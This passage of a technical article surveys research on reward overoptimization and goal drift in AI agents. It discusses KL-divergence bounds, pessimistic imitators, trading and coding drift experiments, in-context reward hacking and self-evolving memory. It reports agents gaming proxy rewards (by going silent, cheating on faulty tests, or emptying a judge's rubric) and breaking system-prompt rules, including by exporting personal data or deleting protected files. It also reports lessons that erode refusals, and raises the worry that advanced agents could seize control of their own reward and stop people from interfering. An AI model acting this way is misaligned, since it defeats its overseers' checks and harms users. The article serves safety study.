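5. An agent that adopts this policy diverges from the imitator by at most Δ · ln 2 nats over the rest of the task. (The published theorem divides by ln 2, which gives a looser limit.)

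For example, if the modification takes 100 bits, the added divergence is at most 69 nats, whether the rest of the task lasts a thousand actions or a million. After the agent has taken a few near-optimal actions, the modified programs predict its behavior better than the others do. The imitator then assigns high probability to further near-optimal actions, so continuing to take them adds very little divergence.

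The extra bits describe the event, the proxy objective and the target reward, and include a fixed amount of code for finding the policy. Cohen and colleagues say the fixed part is small but don't calculate its size, so the theorem doesn't establish that a particular budget, such as 20 nats, is unsafe.

An agent can wait for an unprecedented event because, by the chain rule, it uses none of its divergence budget while it behaves exactly like the imitator. The event can be trivial, such as the task reaching a certain step number. More training data rules out some of these events, but simple ones remain. After a trillion steps, "step ten trillion" is still a short description of something new. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. A safe budget can therefore hardly grow as the data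 increase.

This is consistent with the single-run KL bound, which depends on s, the scale of the proxy's errors under the reference policy. Here the reference policy is the imitator, which assigns some probability to behavior that people would never show. A developer who measured errors only on human behavior would miss the proxy's errors on this other behavior and use too small a value of s.

The theorem shows that an agent can reach a high proxy reward with little divergence. Whether this is harmful depends on what the agent must do to get a nearly perfect proxy score. The result would be welcome for a good proxy, but Cohen and colleagues are mainly concerned with advanced agents that could get such a score by taking control of their own reward and preventing people from interfering.

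Other measures of distance don't necessarily solve the problem. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a limit on total variation distance, which measures the absolute change in probabilities, only actions that are optimal for the proxy become more likely. This is a problem even when the reference is a perfect copy of the trusted person. A finite KL divergence at least rules out any action the reference never takes.

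### An agent that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues also tested part of this argument in a language model. An agent played a teacher talking to a student and was rewarded for how positive the student's replies sounded, which a small sentiment model scored from 0 to 1. The base version of Mixtral-8x7B, which was trained only to predict text, played the student and served as the agent's reference. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens.

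At first, the researchers tried a constant KL penalty per token. Once the agent found a strategy with a high reward, the penalty became too small to matter. A stronger penalty prevented the agent from learning at all. They therefore built the policy so that its total divergence could not exceed 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

The agents learned to leave their turns empty. The student often replied with nothing too, which the sentiment model scored as neutral, at 0.5. Short turns left room for more replies and therefore more rewards. The agents used most of their divergence budget to establish this pattern in the first few turns, and continuing it used little more. With 20 nats, they also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more turns. With 10 nats, the budget was too small for this change, and they were only moderately successful at keeping the conversation silent.

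A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher repeatedly answers a student with silence in even one in 22,000 real conversations. They conclude that the agent had probably moved more than 10 nats from the human data, even though it stayed within 10 nats of the model trained on that data. GPT-3.5, used as a judge, picked the original model's conversations over those of the 10-nat agents 84.7% of the time and over those of the 20-nat agents 88.7% of the time.

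The researchers then continued training with conversations of 512 tokens and the same total budgets, which halved the average divergence allowed per token. The share of empty turns stayed about the same with 10 nats and rose with 20, although it should have fallen if the per-token average controlled behavior. This happened because the agents could stay silent for longer once they had used the divergence needed to establish the silence.

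The experiment supports the idea that switching to a simple pattern adds divergence mostly once, at the switch. The theorem also depends on policies with nearly the highest proxy reward being generally simple, which the experiment doesn't test. Silence is simple for reasons unrelated to this particular reward. The results come from only three agents at each divergence limit, after the researchers dropped a fourth 10-nat agent that had learned poorly. The trained part of each policy was a single layer on top of Mixtral's internal activity, which might itself favor simple behavior. Mixtral is also far weaker than the models of 2026, and it is unclear whether a better imitator would give such patterns less probability.

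### A pessimistic imitator

To avoid the problem, Cohen and colleagues propose using a "pessimistic imitator" as the reference, which asks for help when it is uncertain. It keeps a set of programs that still explain the demonstrations well enough, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. Suppose two programs remain. One gives actions A and B probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the other gives them 60% and 40%. The imitator then takes A with 60% probability and B with 10%, and asks a person what to do with the remaining 30% probability.

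If the set includes the program that correctly describes the demonstrator, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator would. A limit on an agent's KL divergence from the imitator then limits its divergence from the demonstrator by at least as much. If the demonstrator would never take an action, the agent can't take it either. Developers can make the correct program as likely as they want to stay in the set forever by lowering the threshold for keeping programs. But a lower threshold also keeps more wrong programs, which leads to more disagreement and more requests for help.

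This fixes the errors in the reference, but the size of the total budget still matters. With a budget of 10 nats for a whole task, an agent could have about a 76% chance of doing something that the demonstrator does in one task out of a million.

The imitator asks for help less often over time. The sum of pₜ³ over all steps is finite, where pₜ is the probability that it asks at step t, so pₜ goes to zero. But the total number of requests can still grow without limit. For example, a probability of 1/√t would satisfy this condition and lead to about 2,000 requests in the first million steps. An agent in an unfamiliar situation may also have to wait for a person just when a quick decision is needed.

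Nobody has tested the proposal on a language model, because the ideal version is impossible to compute in practice and Cohen and colleagues leave open how to approximate it. They suggest a group of separately trained models might be a first step. But they are reluctant to rely on such a group where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that it covers every important explanation of the demonstrator's behavior.

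## Can an agent with fixed weights drift from its goal as its context grows?

An agent with fixed weights can still drift from its goal, because its behavior also depends on its context, which grows as it reads and acts. A single-run bound can hold while this happens, because it covers only the kinds of histories that came up in training.

### One policy, many histories

With frozen weights, a policy is a fixed map from everything in the agent's context to action probabilities. If an agent follows an instruction 99% of the time after five steps and 40% of the time after 500, both rates were already fixed when training ended.

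*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023) gives a theoretical reason to expect such differences. In its framework, if a model has any chance of showing a behavior, some prompt can elicit it, and longer prompts can make it more likely. For example, suppose a model acts like a mixture of an obedient character and a careless one, and the odds of the careless one are one in a million. If each new line of context is four times as likely to come from the careless character, the odds are about even after ten lines. The theorem concerns prompts chosen to cause the behavior, so it doesn't show that ordinary work would produce such prompts.

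### What would have to be true of the deployment histories?

Treat each history as a prompt and the agent's next action as the response. Let P be the distribution of histories in the training run, Q the distribution in deployment, and K the average KL divergence from the reference policy under P. The KL bound carries over to deployment under three conditions:

- No history is more than M times as common under Q as under P, for some finite M.
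- At every history in Q, the proxy's error has a sub-Gaussian scale of at most s under the reference policy.
- The true reward for an action in a given history is the same as in training. If the operator sets a goal in the prompt, the true reward has to include pursuing it.

As with old prompts after fine-tuning, the average divergence under Q is then at most M · K, which gives:

rise in average error in deployment ≤ s · √(2 · M · K)

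M, the largest ratio of a history's probability in deployment to its probability in training, can be very large. Suppose histories of more than 100,000 tokens make up one in a million in training and one in ten in deployment. M is then at least 100,000, so even if the average divergence in training is 0.01 nats, the bound allows an average of 1,000 nats in deployment. Small differences also multiply over a long task. If each of 10,000 observations is 1% more likely in deployment than in training, the whole history is about 10⁴³ times as likely. For long tasks, developers would instead need evidence that the agent's behavior depends only on certain features of the history, and that training covered those features well.

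Even if all three conditions hold, the guarantee only compares the policy with its reference on the same histories. If the reference stops pursuing its goal after 100,000 tokens, an identical policy will too, even though the divergence between them is zero.

*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) builds a similar condition into training. It fits the reward model and the policy to the worst distribution within a set distance of the training data. Developers would still have to show that deployment stays within that distance, and one long session is weak evidence of that. Tang and colleagues' theory, for example, assumes that test prompts are independent, but a thousand histories from one session are not, because each contains the one before it.

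### Drift in a simulated trading job

Arike and colleagues had language models act as portfolio managers at a fictional investment firm. The system prompt set a goal, such as minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. At each step, which represented one quarter, the agent used tools to buy and sell stocks. Every stock suited either the assigned goal or a competing one, such as profit. News articles and emails from stakeholders pushed the agent toward the competing goal, but none contained a direct instruction to switch.

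They scored drift in two ways, both relative to a baseline run without pressure:

- Drift through action is the share of the available budget that the agent invested in goal-aligned stocks in the baseline run, minus that share in the test run.
- Drift through inaction is the share of the final portfolio still in stocks that serve the other goal, minus that share in the baseline run.

If an agent put 80% of its budget into aligned stocks in the baseline run and 60% under pressure, its action score is 0.2. Negative scores count as zero.

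After 30 steps under pressure, agents with a simple instruction to maximize profit had action scores of 0.51 to 0.93. Agents with a simple instruction to minimize emissions scored 0.25 to 0.37. The more capable models didn't always drift less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o both scored above 0.9 on the profit goal, while two smaller models scored between 0.5 and 0.6. An explicit instruction to pursue only the assigned goal nearly eliminated the drift.

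In a harder test, the agent first pursued profit as a means to its emissions goal, then had to notice that the fund had reached its target size and switch back. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of seeking profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted through action in 240 runs, even after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens, and drifted only slightly through inaction. Across models, drift scores were consistently higher for inaction than for action, so agents were more likely to keep the wrong stocks than to buy more of them.

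To find the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking phase with one message of the same length that repeated a single token. Drift fell sharply in almost every case, so context length alone explains little of the drift. They then kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's own with random strings. The agents drifted more when the context contained more of these strings, which suggests that the agents were continuing the pattern of their earlier replies. But most of the correlations with the original drift scores were not statistically significant. An agent that copies random strings can't use its trading tools, so it gets a high drift score whether or not it has lost its goal.

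### Inheriting another agent's drift

Menon and colleagues repeated the trading test with newer models and an even more explicit prompt. Under direct pressure, GPT-4o mini drifted, while all the newer models showed zero or near-zero drift for 30 steps. The researchers then had each newer model take over for ten steps after GPT-4o mini had drifted.

| Model | Takes over after drift under pressure | Takes over after a 32-step detour to another goal | Adopts a new goal after pursuing the opposite one |
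|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Recovers | Recovers | Yes |
| GPT-5 mini | Recovers | Does not reliably recover | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Adopts the drift | Does not reliably recover | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | Recovers partly | Does not reliably recover | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Does not reliably recover | Does not reliably recover | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | Recovers partly | Does not reliably recover | Yes |
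| Qwen3-235B | Adopts the drift | Does not reliably recover | No |

In the last column, the history came from the same model, which had pursued profit for 15 steps before the researchers changed the goal in the system prompt to cutting emissions. Qwen3 and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit.

These results fit the formal argument. A model that resists pressure would almost never produce GPT-4o mini's history itself, so good behavior on its own histories is weak evidence of how it will behave after taking over from GPT-4o mini. However, all the takeovers under pressure started from one GPT-4o mini run, with ten repetitions per model, and a different run might have been easier or harder to recover from.

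The effect was also weaker in a second task, where agents ordered an emergency room queue. They had instructions to put insured patients first but faced pressure to put the sickest first. Of the agents that took over from GPT-4o mini under pressure, only Qwen3 drifted notably. Menon and colleagues suspect that the simpler task made the right action clearer.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) showed in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that a model's earlier errors can make later errors more likely, which is a possible mechanism for drift. Their task had no competing goals. Models looked up numbers in a list and kept a running total. The researchers edited each model's earlier answers to contain a chosen share of errors, keeping the history about the same length. Accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level even when the history had no errors, and it fell further as the share of errors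 rose. Larger models were just as susceptible to the errors, but models that reasoned before answering were not affected.

So a model can continue a bad pattern without its goal changing. Reasoning also helped in the trading test, but it wasn't enough. The thinking versions of Claude and Gemini often identified the right goal and still failed to sell the wrong stocks.

### Drift toward trained values

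Some drift moves an agent toward values it learned in training. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 12 programming tasks in a row. The system prompt included a rule that favored one value over another, such as skipping a security check to save time, and comments in the code argued for breaking the rule. They also ran each experiment with the values reversed, so in this example the rule favored security and the comments favored speed.

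GPT-5 mini broke the rule against the security check more and more often, reaching 100% of runs by the ninth task. It rarely drifted in the reverse experiment. GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 also began to anonymize user data against instructions when comments raised privacy concerns, but hardly ever did the opposite. Grok Code Fast 1, however, sometimes exported personal data despite a rule to anonymize it, citing the comments in the code.

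For a reward bound, it matters whether drift raises or lowers the true reward. GPT-5 mini got worse if the true reward is obedience to the system prompt, but the same behavior might count as an improvement if the reward also includes security. A developer has to choose between these definitions before measuring drift, and using a score based only on the instruction means choosing obedience by default.

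### Does drift level off?

Drift might also settle at some level instead of growing for as long as a conversation lasts. Dongre and colleagues propose a simple model of this:

next drift = current drift + systematic change + noise − effect of any reminder

If each turn removes 20% of the current drift and adds one unit, drift approaches five units, where each turn removes as much as it adds. Reminders that remove another half unit per turn would lower that level to 2.5 units.

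The experiments used conversations of about eight to ten turns. In one task, a model had to keep writing three formal bullet points while later messages asked for a more casual style. In another, models played customers who were shopping or booking flights. The models' KL divergence from GPT-4.1 stayed within a fairly narrow band in both tasks. Reminding the simulated customers of their goal at turns 4 and 7 reduced the average divergence by 6% to 12% and raised an automatic judge's alignment scores by 16% to 27%.

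The evidence for a force that pulls models back is weaker. Dongre and colleagues fitted a line to how much the divergence changes from one turn to the next:

change = a + b · (current divergence)

A negative b means that high values tend to fall, and the estimated equilibrium is −a/b. Without reminders, b ranged from −0.96 to −1.43 in the bullet-point task. But independent random values around a fixed average would give b = −1, because a high value is usually followed by an ordinary one. The estimates are therefore compatible with drift not accumulating, but they don't show that anything corrects drift once it occurs.

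Two of the results with reminders also fit the model poorly. The estimated equilibrium for Llama 3.1 70B rose slightly, from 14.8 to 15.7. For Llama 3.1 8B, b was −2.44, which implies that each deviation from equilibrium is followed by one 1.44 times as large in the opposite direction, so the process never settles.

Ten turns are also too few to rule out slow growth. An increase of 0.1 nats per turn would add 100 nats over 1,000 turns but only one nat over ten, which is less than the unexplained variation in the Llama results (1.3 to 5.3 nats).

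*When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (Zhu and Yuan, 2026) also found a stable average. It gave seven models a lasting rule and checked whether they completed a later request while still obeying the rule. The average success rate stayed between 90% and 92% from turn 3 to turn 12. Individual models ranged from 62.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which lost 10 points over those turns, to 100% for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

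An average can also hide decay in one type of rule. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) tested models on a debugging task with formatting rules, and filled their context with descriptions of extra tools. Mistral Large 3 followed a ban on bullet points 73% of the time at turn 5 and 33% at turn 16. It always included a required incident number, so a monitor that checked only for that number would have missed the decline. Two other models showed the same pattern, while Gemma 4 31B followed the rules almost perfectly throughout. Repeating the rules early enough restored compliance.

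Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, studied much longer sessions. They copied the context at 12 points in a real coding session of 9,643 agent steps, then gave each copy to models and asked unrelated questions, such as which programming language they liked best. As a control, they asked the same questions after meaningless filler of equal length. On a 0-to-3 scale of how much a model sounded like a standard assistant, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower after the real session than after the filler. The gap often appeared at the earliest point and persisted without steadily growing. One short exchange restating the expected manner restored it in nearly all the models tested. But the contexts were only about 30,000 characters long, far shorter than the session itself, so the results don't show what happens as a context keeps growing.

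Drift can also level off away from the goal. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had models debate controversial topics for 20 turns. When a model debated a copy of itself, the conversation moved from a common starting point toward a style typical of that model, whatever the topic. When different models debated, each shifted toward the other's style, and some models had more influence than others. Both agents can therefore settle into a stable pattern that nobody asked for.

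*Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) argues on conceptual grounds against an equilibrium. It claims that drift can slow but never reverse while the conversation continues, because the uncorrected text stays in the context. The experiments contradict this as a general rule. GPT-5.1 returned to zero drift with GPT-4o mini's entire record still in its context, and reminders worked even though the earlier text remained. Old text can keep influencing a model, as the inherited drift shows, but newer text can outweigh it.

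### What do the scores measure?

A drift score compares behavior with a standard, and some of the difference may be unrelated to goals. Arike and colleagues set negative scores to zero before averaging, so random variation alone produces a positive average. If an agent's share of aligned investments is equally likely to be 0.1 above or below its baseline, the average score is 0.05 even without systematic drift.

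Menon and colleagues used a different formula:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 · (aligned − misaligned)/total

An agent with 90% of its money in aligned stocks and 10% in misaligned ones scores 0.1. An agent that holds only cash scores 0.5, the same as one that splits its money evenly between aligned and misaligned stocks. Ambiguous instructions can also raise the score. GPT-5 mini drifted after taking over from GPT-4o mini when the prompt didn't clearly say that its budget included the stocks it already held. When the prompt made this clear, it consistently followed the goal.

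Limited ability can also look like drift. In *Push Your Agent*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to collect a set number of valid items. The agents completed many of the 50-item tasks but only three of the nine 100-item tasks in each condition. An agent that stops early may have dropped the goal, or it may have miscounted. Saebo and colleagues tried to separate drift from error by having another model judge whether each violation was intentional. The judge confirmed that GPT-5 mini's move toward security was intentional, but did not confirm this for some of the violations that occurred without any pressure, which may have been mistakes.

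An agent may also drift because its context no longer contains the instruction. Agents often summarize older parts of their context to save space, and a summary can leave out a rule. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested seven models on requests that a rule in their context prohibited. With the full context, they never broke the rule. After one round of summarizing, they broke it 30% of the time. In a subset of five models, an automatic judge checked which summaries still contained the rule. The violation rate was 0% when the summary kept the rule and 38% when it didn't. For one model, Chen also removed the rule from a summary by hand. The model then broke the rule 60% of the time, and restoring it brought violations back to zero. Training an agent to be more obedient wouldn't fix this kind of failure, because the agent no longer has the rule to obey.

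Missing information can't explain every failure. Zhu and Yuan copied each conversation and asked one copy to restate the rule while the other continued with the task. In 88.6% of the failures, the model could state the rule it had broken.

Arjmandi (2026), in *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes*, argues that "goal drift" combines two problems, abandoning a plan and keeping the plan but applying it to the wrong object. In a small test on one video game, removing the external store that held an agent's plan raised the abandonment score from 0 to 1, while the score for wrong objects stayed at 0. But that agent never saw the plan it was scored against, so the score doesn't show that it gave up a goal it once had. None of the 52 runs completed a level.

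Even a perfect measure of changed behavior wouldn't show whether the change was bad. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) notes that testers have no standard way to distinguish drift from acceptable adaptation, such as changing priorities after new intelligence arrives.

### Instructed goals and trained objectives

Arike and colleagues acknowledge that the trading experiments tested only goals assigned in a prompt. Losing such a goal is weak evidence about the objectives a model acquired in training. Pressure worked best when it appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, which developers train models to value, so an agent that gives up its assigned goal in response to these appeals may be acting on its training.

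Trained behavior also seems harder to lose than an instruction in the context, because summarizing the context can delete the instruction but doesn't change the weights. In Chen's tests, summarizing raised violations by 50 percentage points for rules specific to an organization, such as a spending limit, but by only 6 points for safety norms that models often follow without being told, such as not revealing private data.

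But the context can also weaken trained behavior. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked a pattern in models' internal activity that corresponds to the usual assistant character, over conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed close to that character when they helped with coding or writing, but moved much further from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. This change in character is not necessarily a change in objectives, but it depends on the kind of history, as the formal argument predicts.

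## What if the agent optimizes or stores lessons during deployment?

An agent that tries an answer, sees a score or a reaction, and then revises is optimizing again. This differs from drift in a growing context, where no score guides the change. The feedback, such as a test result, a customer rating or another model's grade, is a new proxy reward. Usually no penalty keeps the agent near a reference policy, and a bound from the training run doesn't cover the new proxy or the extra optimization.

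### Choosing the best of many attempts

The simplest case is best-of-n sampling, here with the deployment score choosing among n independent responses. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove the KL limit behind the earlier best-of-n table:

KL from the sampling policy ≤ ln n − (n − 1)/n

To see where the formula comes from, let u be the share of the sampling policy's responses that score no higher than a given response. For a single draw, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n draws falls below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ. Its density is therefore n · uⁿ⁻¹, which is also the ratio of the response's new probability to its old one. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio:

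ln n + (n − 1) · E[ln u] = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The last step holds because ln u averages −1/n for the best of n draws. The formula is nearly exact when the sampler rarely gives the same response twice, but otherwise it can be far too high. For example, with two equally likely responses, the divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, however large n gets.

Choosing the best of 1,000 attempts can therefore add about 5.9 nats that were not included in any limit during training. If an agent does this at each of 20 steps, the total can reach 118 nats. Selection has its own single-run bound: at 5.9 nats, the average error can rise by at most 3.4s, but s must now describe the errors of the deployment score on the deployed agent's responses.

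Developers also can't simply add 5.9 nats to the divergence from training. Suppose training raises the probability of an exploit from one in a million to one in a thousand, and the deployment score ranks the exploit first. If we count only whether the exploit occurs, training moved the policy by 0.006 nats. The highest-scoring of 1,000 responses is then the exploit 63% of the time, which puts the agent 8.1 nats from the original reference, compared with about 5.9 from adding the two divergences. Wahi (2026) similarly argues in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that a rewritten prompt can make an exploit more common before selection amplifies it.

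A larger divergence isn't always more harmful, though. Wahi gives an example with five possible outputs and an average true reward of 0.31 before selection. If the score overrates rare, poor outputs, the true reward rises to 0.68 with eight candidates and falls to about 0.10 with 1,000. If the score instead overrates the most common output, which is worthless, selection lowers the true reward from the start. Always returning that common output requires a divergence of only 0.69 nats, compared with 5.3 nats for the rare output that scores highest in the first case.

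One remedy is to pick a candidate at random, giving higher-scoring ones a greater chance. Aminian and colleagues found that this reduces overoptimization, especially when the proxy is poor.

### When each attempt builds on the last

Repeated refinement can move an agent much further from its first-attempt behavior than the best-of-n formula allows, because the formula assumes independent attempts. Suppose finding an exploit is like opening a lock with a ten-digit combination, and the score rises with each correct digit. An independent guess has a one in ten billion chance of opening the lock. An agent that sees the score can fix one digit at a time and open it within 100 attempts. Its final answer is then 23 nats from its first-attempt behavior, while the formula allows only 3.6 nats for 100 independent attempts.

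Refinement can also fall short of the formula, for instance if the agent barely edits its first answer. In either case the weights stay fixed, so a KL limit from training can hold throughout.

### In-context reward hacking

In-context reward hacking occurs when an agent's refinements raise the score but make the results worse or cause harmful side effects. Pan, Jones and colleagues first demonstrated it in 2024, and *LCO* (Wan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways it can happen. In output refinement, the agent revises what it produces. For example, a GPT-4 agent that rewrote tweets for more engagement also made them more toxic. In policy refinement, the agent changes its strategy after an obstacle. For example, a GPT-3.5 agent tried to delete protected files to complete its task.

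Wan and colleagues tested both routes on four models, using simulated tools for the second. They also tested a safeguard in which the model lists safety constraints for the task, then generates, combines and rewrites several candidates. GPT-4o picks the final one based on safety and effectiveness.

| Model | Runs where tweets grew more toxic | With safeguard | Tool tasks with unsafe behavior | With safeguard |
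|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 54.5% | 46.2% | 31.7% | 7.0% |
| GPT-4 | 76.0% | 36.7% | 22.2% | 7.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 68.8% | 42.9% | 21.5% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 85.0% | 52.6% | 33.1% | 6.3% |

Random variation alone would make toxicity rise in about half the runs, so GPT-3.5's figure in the first column is less alarming than it looks. With the safeguard, toxicity rose in about half the runs or fewer for most models.

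Failures can include harm to the main objective as well as side effects, as Pan, He and colleagues (2024) showed in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*. They had one model play both the author and the judge of college application essays. The judge scored an essay and suggested changes, the author rewrote it, and the process repeated five times. Human annotators graded the same essays using the same rubric.

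With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores, which stalled and then fell in the last round. Both kept rising only on grammar and punctuation. With GPT-4, the judge's scores were also inflated, but the human scores for later essays rose too.

The judge's context seems to have caused much of the inflation. A second copy of GPT-3.5 that saw only one essay at a time gave scores close to the human ones. The gap between the judge's scores and the human scores also became statistically insignificant when author and judge saw different numbers of earlier drafts. So the proxy changed during the loop, while a single-run bound assumes a fixed proxy. Grading each draft in a fresh context might prevent much of the inflation.

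### Newer models and faulty tests

*COBALT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both released in 2025, on 184 programming problems. Each problem had a few visible tests, and the researchers swapped the expected outputs of two of them so a correct program would fail both. After each attempt, the model saw one failed test and could revise its program. The researchers used hidden, correct tests to check whether the programs actually worked.

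GPT-5 solved 82.4% of the problems at first, 71.4% after one revision and 78.1% after eight. It often followed a wrong test and then reversed the change when a correct test failed. Claude's score fell from 68.9% to 51.2%, although it improved steadily when all the tests were correct. For most of the models tested, the most common error was reinterpreting the problem so that the wrong test made sense. Shortcuts such as writing the expected answer into the program were less common.

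An agent that follows a wrong test may be trusting it rather than gaming it, since tests are normally good evidence of what a user wants. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) removed this ambiguity by telling agents that the written specification took priority over the tests, then making the two conflict so that an agent could pass only by cheating. On realistic software tasks, allowing up to ten submissions with feedback raised the average cheating rate from 33% to 38% and the success rate on ordinary tasks from 80% to 83%. Most of the cheating therefore didn't depend on repeated feedback.

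When agents could stop and flag a task for a person, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. Hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost zero but also lowered ordinary performance.

Training can also prepare a model for bad feedback. Chen and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning on code made a small Qwen3 model follow wrong tests more often, with identified cases rising from 229 to 855. Adding examples with wrong tests to the training data cut this to 85. The model's score on a separate coding benchmark fell slightly, from 38.0% to 37.4%, possibly because it had become more reluctant to accept feedback.

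### Lessons that outlast the task

Refinement within one conversation ends with the conversation, unless the agent saves what it learned. Many agents now write notes about past tasks, build their own tools or rewrite their instructions. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "misevolution" for cases where such self-improvement causes unintended harm. The paper also covers agents that retrain their own weights, but that is another training run.

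In one experiment, a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B solved software problems for three rounds and summarized the strategies that worked. With these summaries in its context, the agent refused 54.4% of harmful coding requests, down from 99.4%. It produced working harmful code for 20.6% of the requests, up from 0.6%.

A second experiment tested whether agents copy whatever earned good ratings. The researchers wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of past actions and feedback. In one case, a medical agent whose history favored reassurance told a user who had been shot to breathe deeply. Leading models, including GPT-5, chose actions against the interests of users or other stakeholders in more than 60% of cases. Without the histories, no model did so. Because the researchers wrote the histories themselves, the results show how easily a misleading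 history can sway an agent, but not how often such histories arise.

In a longer simulation, a customer service agent behaved safely until about round 60 of 100. Shortly before that, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then began to treat refunds as a way to earn good ratings.

Telling agents to treat memories as references rather than rules helped only partly. The coding agent's refusal rate recovered to 66.9%, and the average rate of harmful choices in the second experiment fell from 71.8% to 51.4%.

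In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether lessons from entirely harmless tasks could do the same. Seven models with fixed weights collected lessons while using websites or doing simulated household chores. The agents retrieved the three most relevant lessons at each step. Every model then carried out harmful requests more often on all three safety benchmarks. On one browser benchmark, the rate rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

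The extra text alone didn't cause this. GPT-4o's rate was 51% with lessons it had gathered as it worked, but 38% when the researchers replaced them with instructions lengthened to match. The lessons described how to get things done but rarely when to decline. Retrieving more of them made the agents less safe, and none of the models recovered as they gained experience.

Some of the increase came from agents becoming more able, rather than more willing, to carry out unsafe tasks. In up to 39% of the cases that changed from safe to unsafe, depending on the model and benchmark, the lessons mainly fixed formatting problems that had stopped the agent from completing the task. Storing lessons about refusing harmful requests reduced the unsafe behavior, but agents then refused harmless requests too.

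### Tools, workflows and prompts

When an agent reuses a tool it made, a mistake can carry over from one task to the next. Shao and colleagues gave agents a harmless task that called for a new tool, then a similar task where a flaw in the tool could matter. For example, an agent might write a program to unpack archives, then use it on an archive designed to overwrite system files. Across eight models, the second task went wrong in 65.5% of cases on average. Sometimes the tool itself was insecure, and sometimes the agent used a sound tool without the necessary checks. These failures show carelessness more than a change of goal, but *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) warns that agents may call early flawed tools repeatedly as their libraries grow.

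Shao and colleagues had a search program improve a coding workflow, the sequence of steps an agent system follows, for 20 rounds, scoring it only on coding performance. The refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The winning workflow looked harmless. It made three attempts and combined them in a final step, which tended to favor the most detailed one. That step may explain most of the drop. If each attempt independently refuses 36.3% of the time and the final step never chooses a refusal over an answer, the system refuses only when all three attempts do, which is 4.8% of the time. Choosing among three attempts adds at most 0.43 nats.

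Automatic prompt rewriting is another way to store the results of optimization. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports on several months of running such systems on contracts, compliance reviews and code. In one prototype, a model rewrote the instructions of a judge that rated code quality from 1 to 5, replacing the whole scoring rubric with a placeholder. The judge stopped giving ratings, so the software filled in a 3 every time. Because 3 was close to the average human rating, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system adopted the empty rubric. In another case, agents reached a 100% pass rate by reading stored answers, while their real rate was 68%.

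Wahi's remedy separates the model that proposes a change from the program that applies it. Fixed checks can reject a change even if a reviewing model approves it, and the system restores the previous prompt when a change lowers performance. Separate test cases and deliberately impossible ones help expose cheating. These measures caught some failures that the reviewing model missed, but the test suites had only 9 to 100 cases each.

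### Stored lessons as a moving reference

An agent with fixed weights and memory m gives response y to task x with probability π(y | x, m). When it saves a lesson, m changes, and the agent starts the next task with the new behavior. If the agent keeps only lessons that improve on its current version, that version is the reference, and it changes with every update.

Small changes can then accumulate, as they do when developers reset the reference between training rounds. Suppose a customer service agent offers unrequested refunds once in 1,000 conversations, and each new lesson doubles the odds. After ten lessons, it offers them about half the time. No single lesson moves the agent more than 0.06 nats, but together the ten lessons move it 2.8 nats from where it began.

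The comparison with training is imperfect because a KL penalty restrains how far each training round moves the policy, but nothing similar restrains how much a note can change behavior. The refund example assumed steady doubling, whereas the simulated agent that collapsed near round 60 seems to have changed because of one experience. Limiting the length of notes or the number of edits doesn't solve this. Wahi points out that a one-line instruction can change behavior substantially, while a long addition may do little.

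On the other hand, people can read a memory. They can delete the lesson about refunds and keep the rest, which is much harder to do with weights. Clearing the whole memory restores the agent's original behavior on a new task if its tools and instructions are also reset.

But someone has to notice the problem first, and a lesson that looks harmless can still make an agent less safe. Even a complete log of changes may not be enough, because the criterion for accepting updates may itself have changed, as the survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) notes. The survey also warns that blocking a harmful action usually leaves the memory that prompted it in place, so the agent may try again. If developers later train a model on the agent's outputs, the lesson can enter the model's weights, and deleting the original note won't remove it from there.

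## What would a guarantee over an agent's whole life require?

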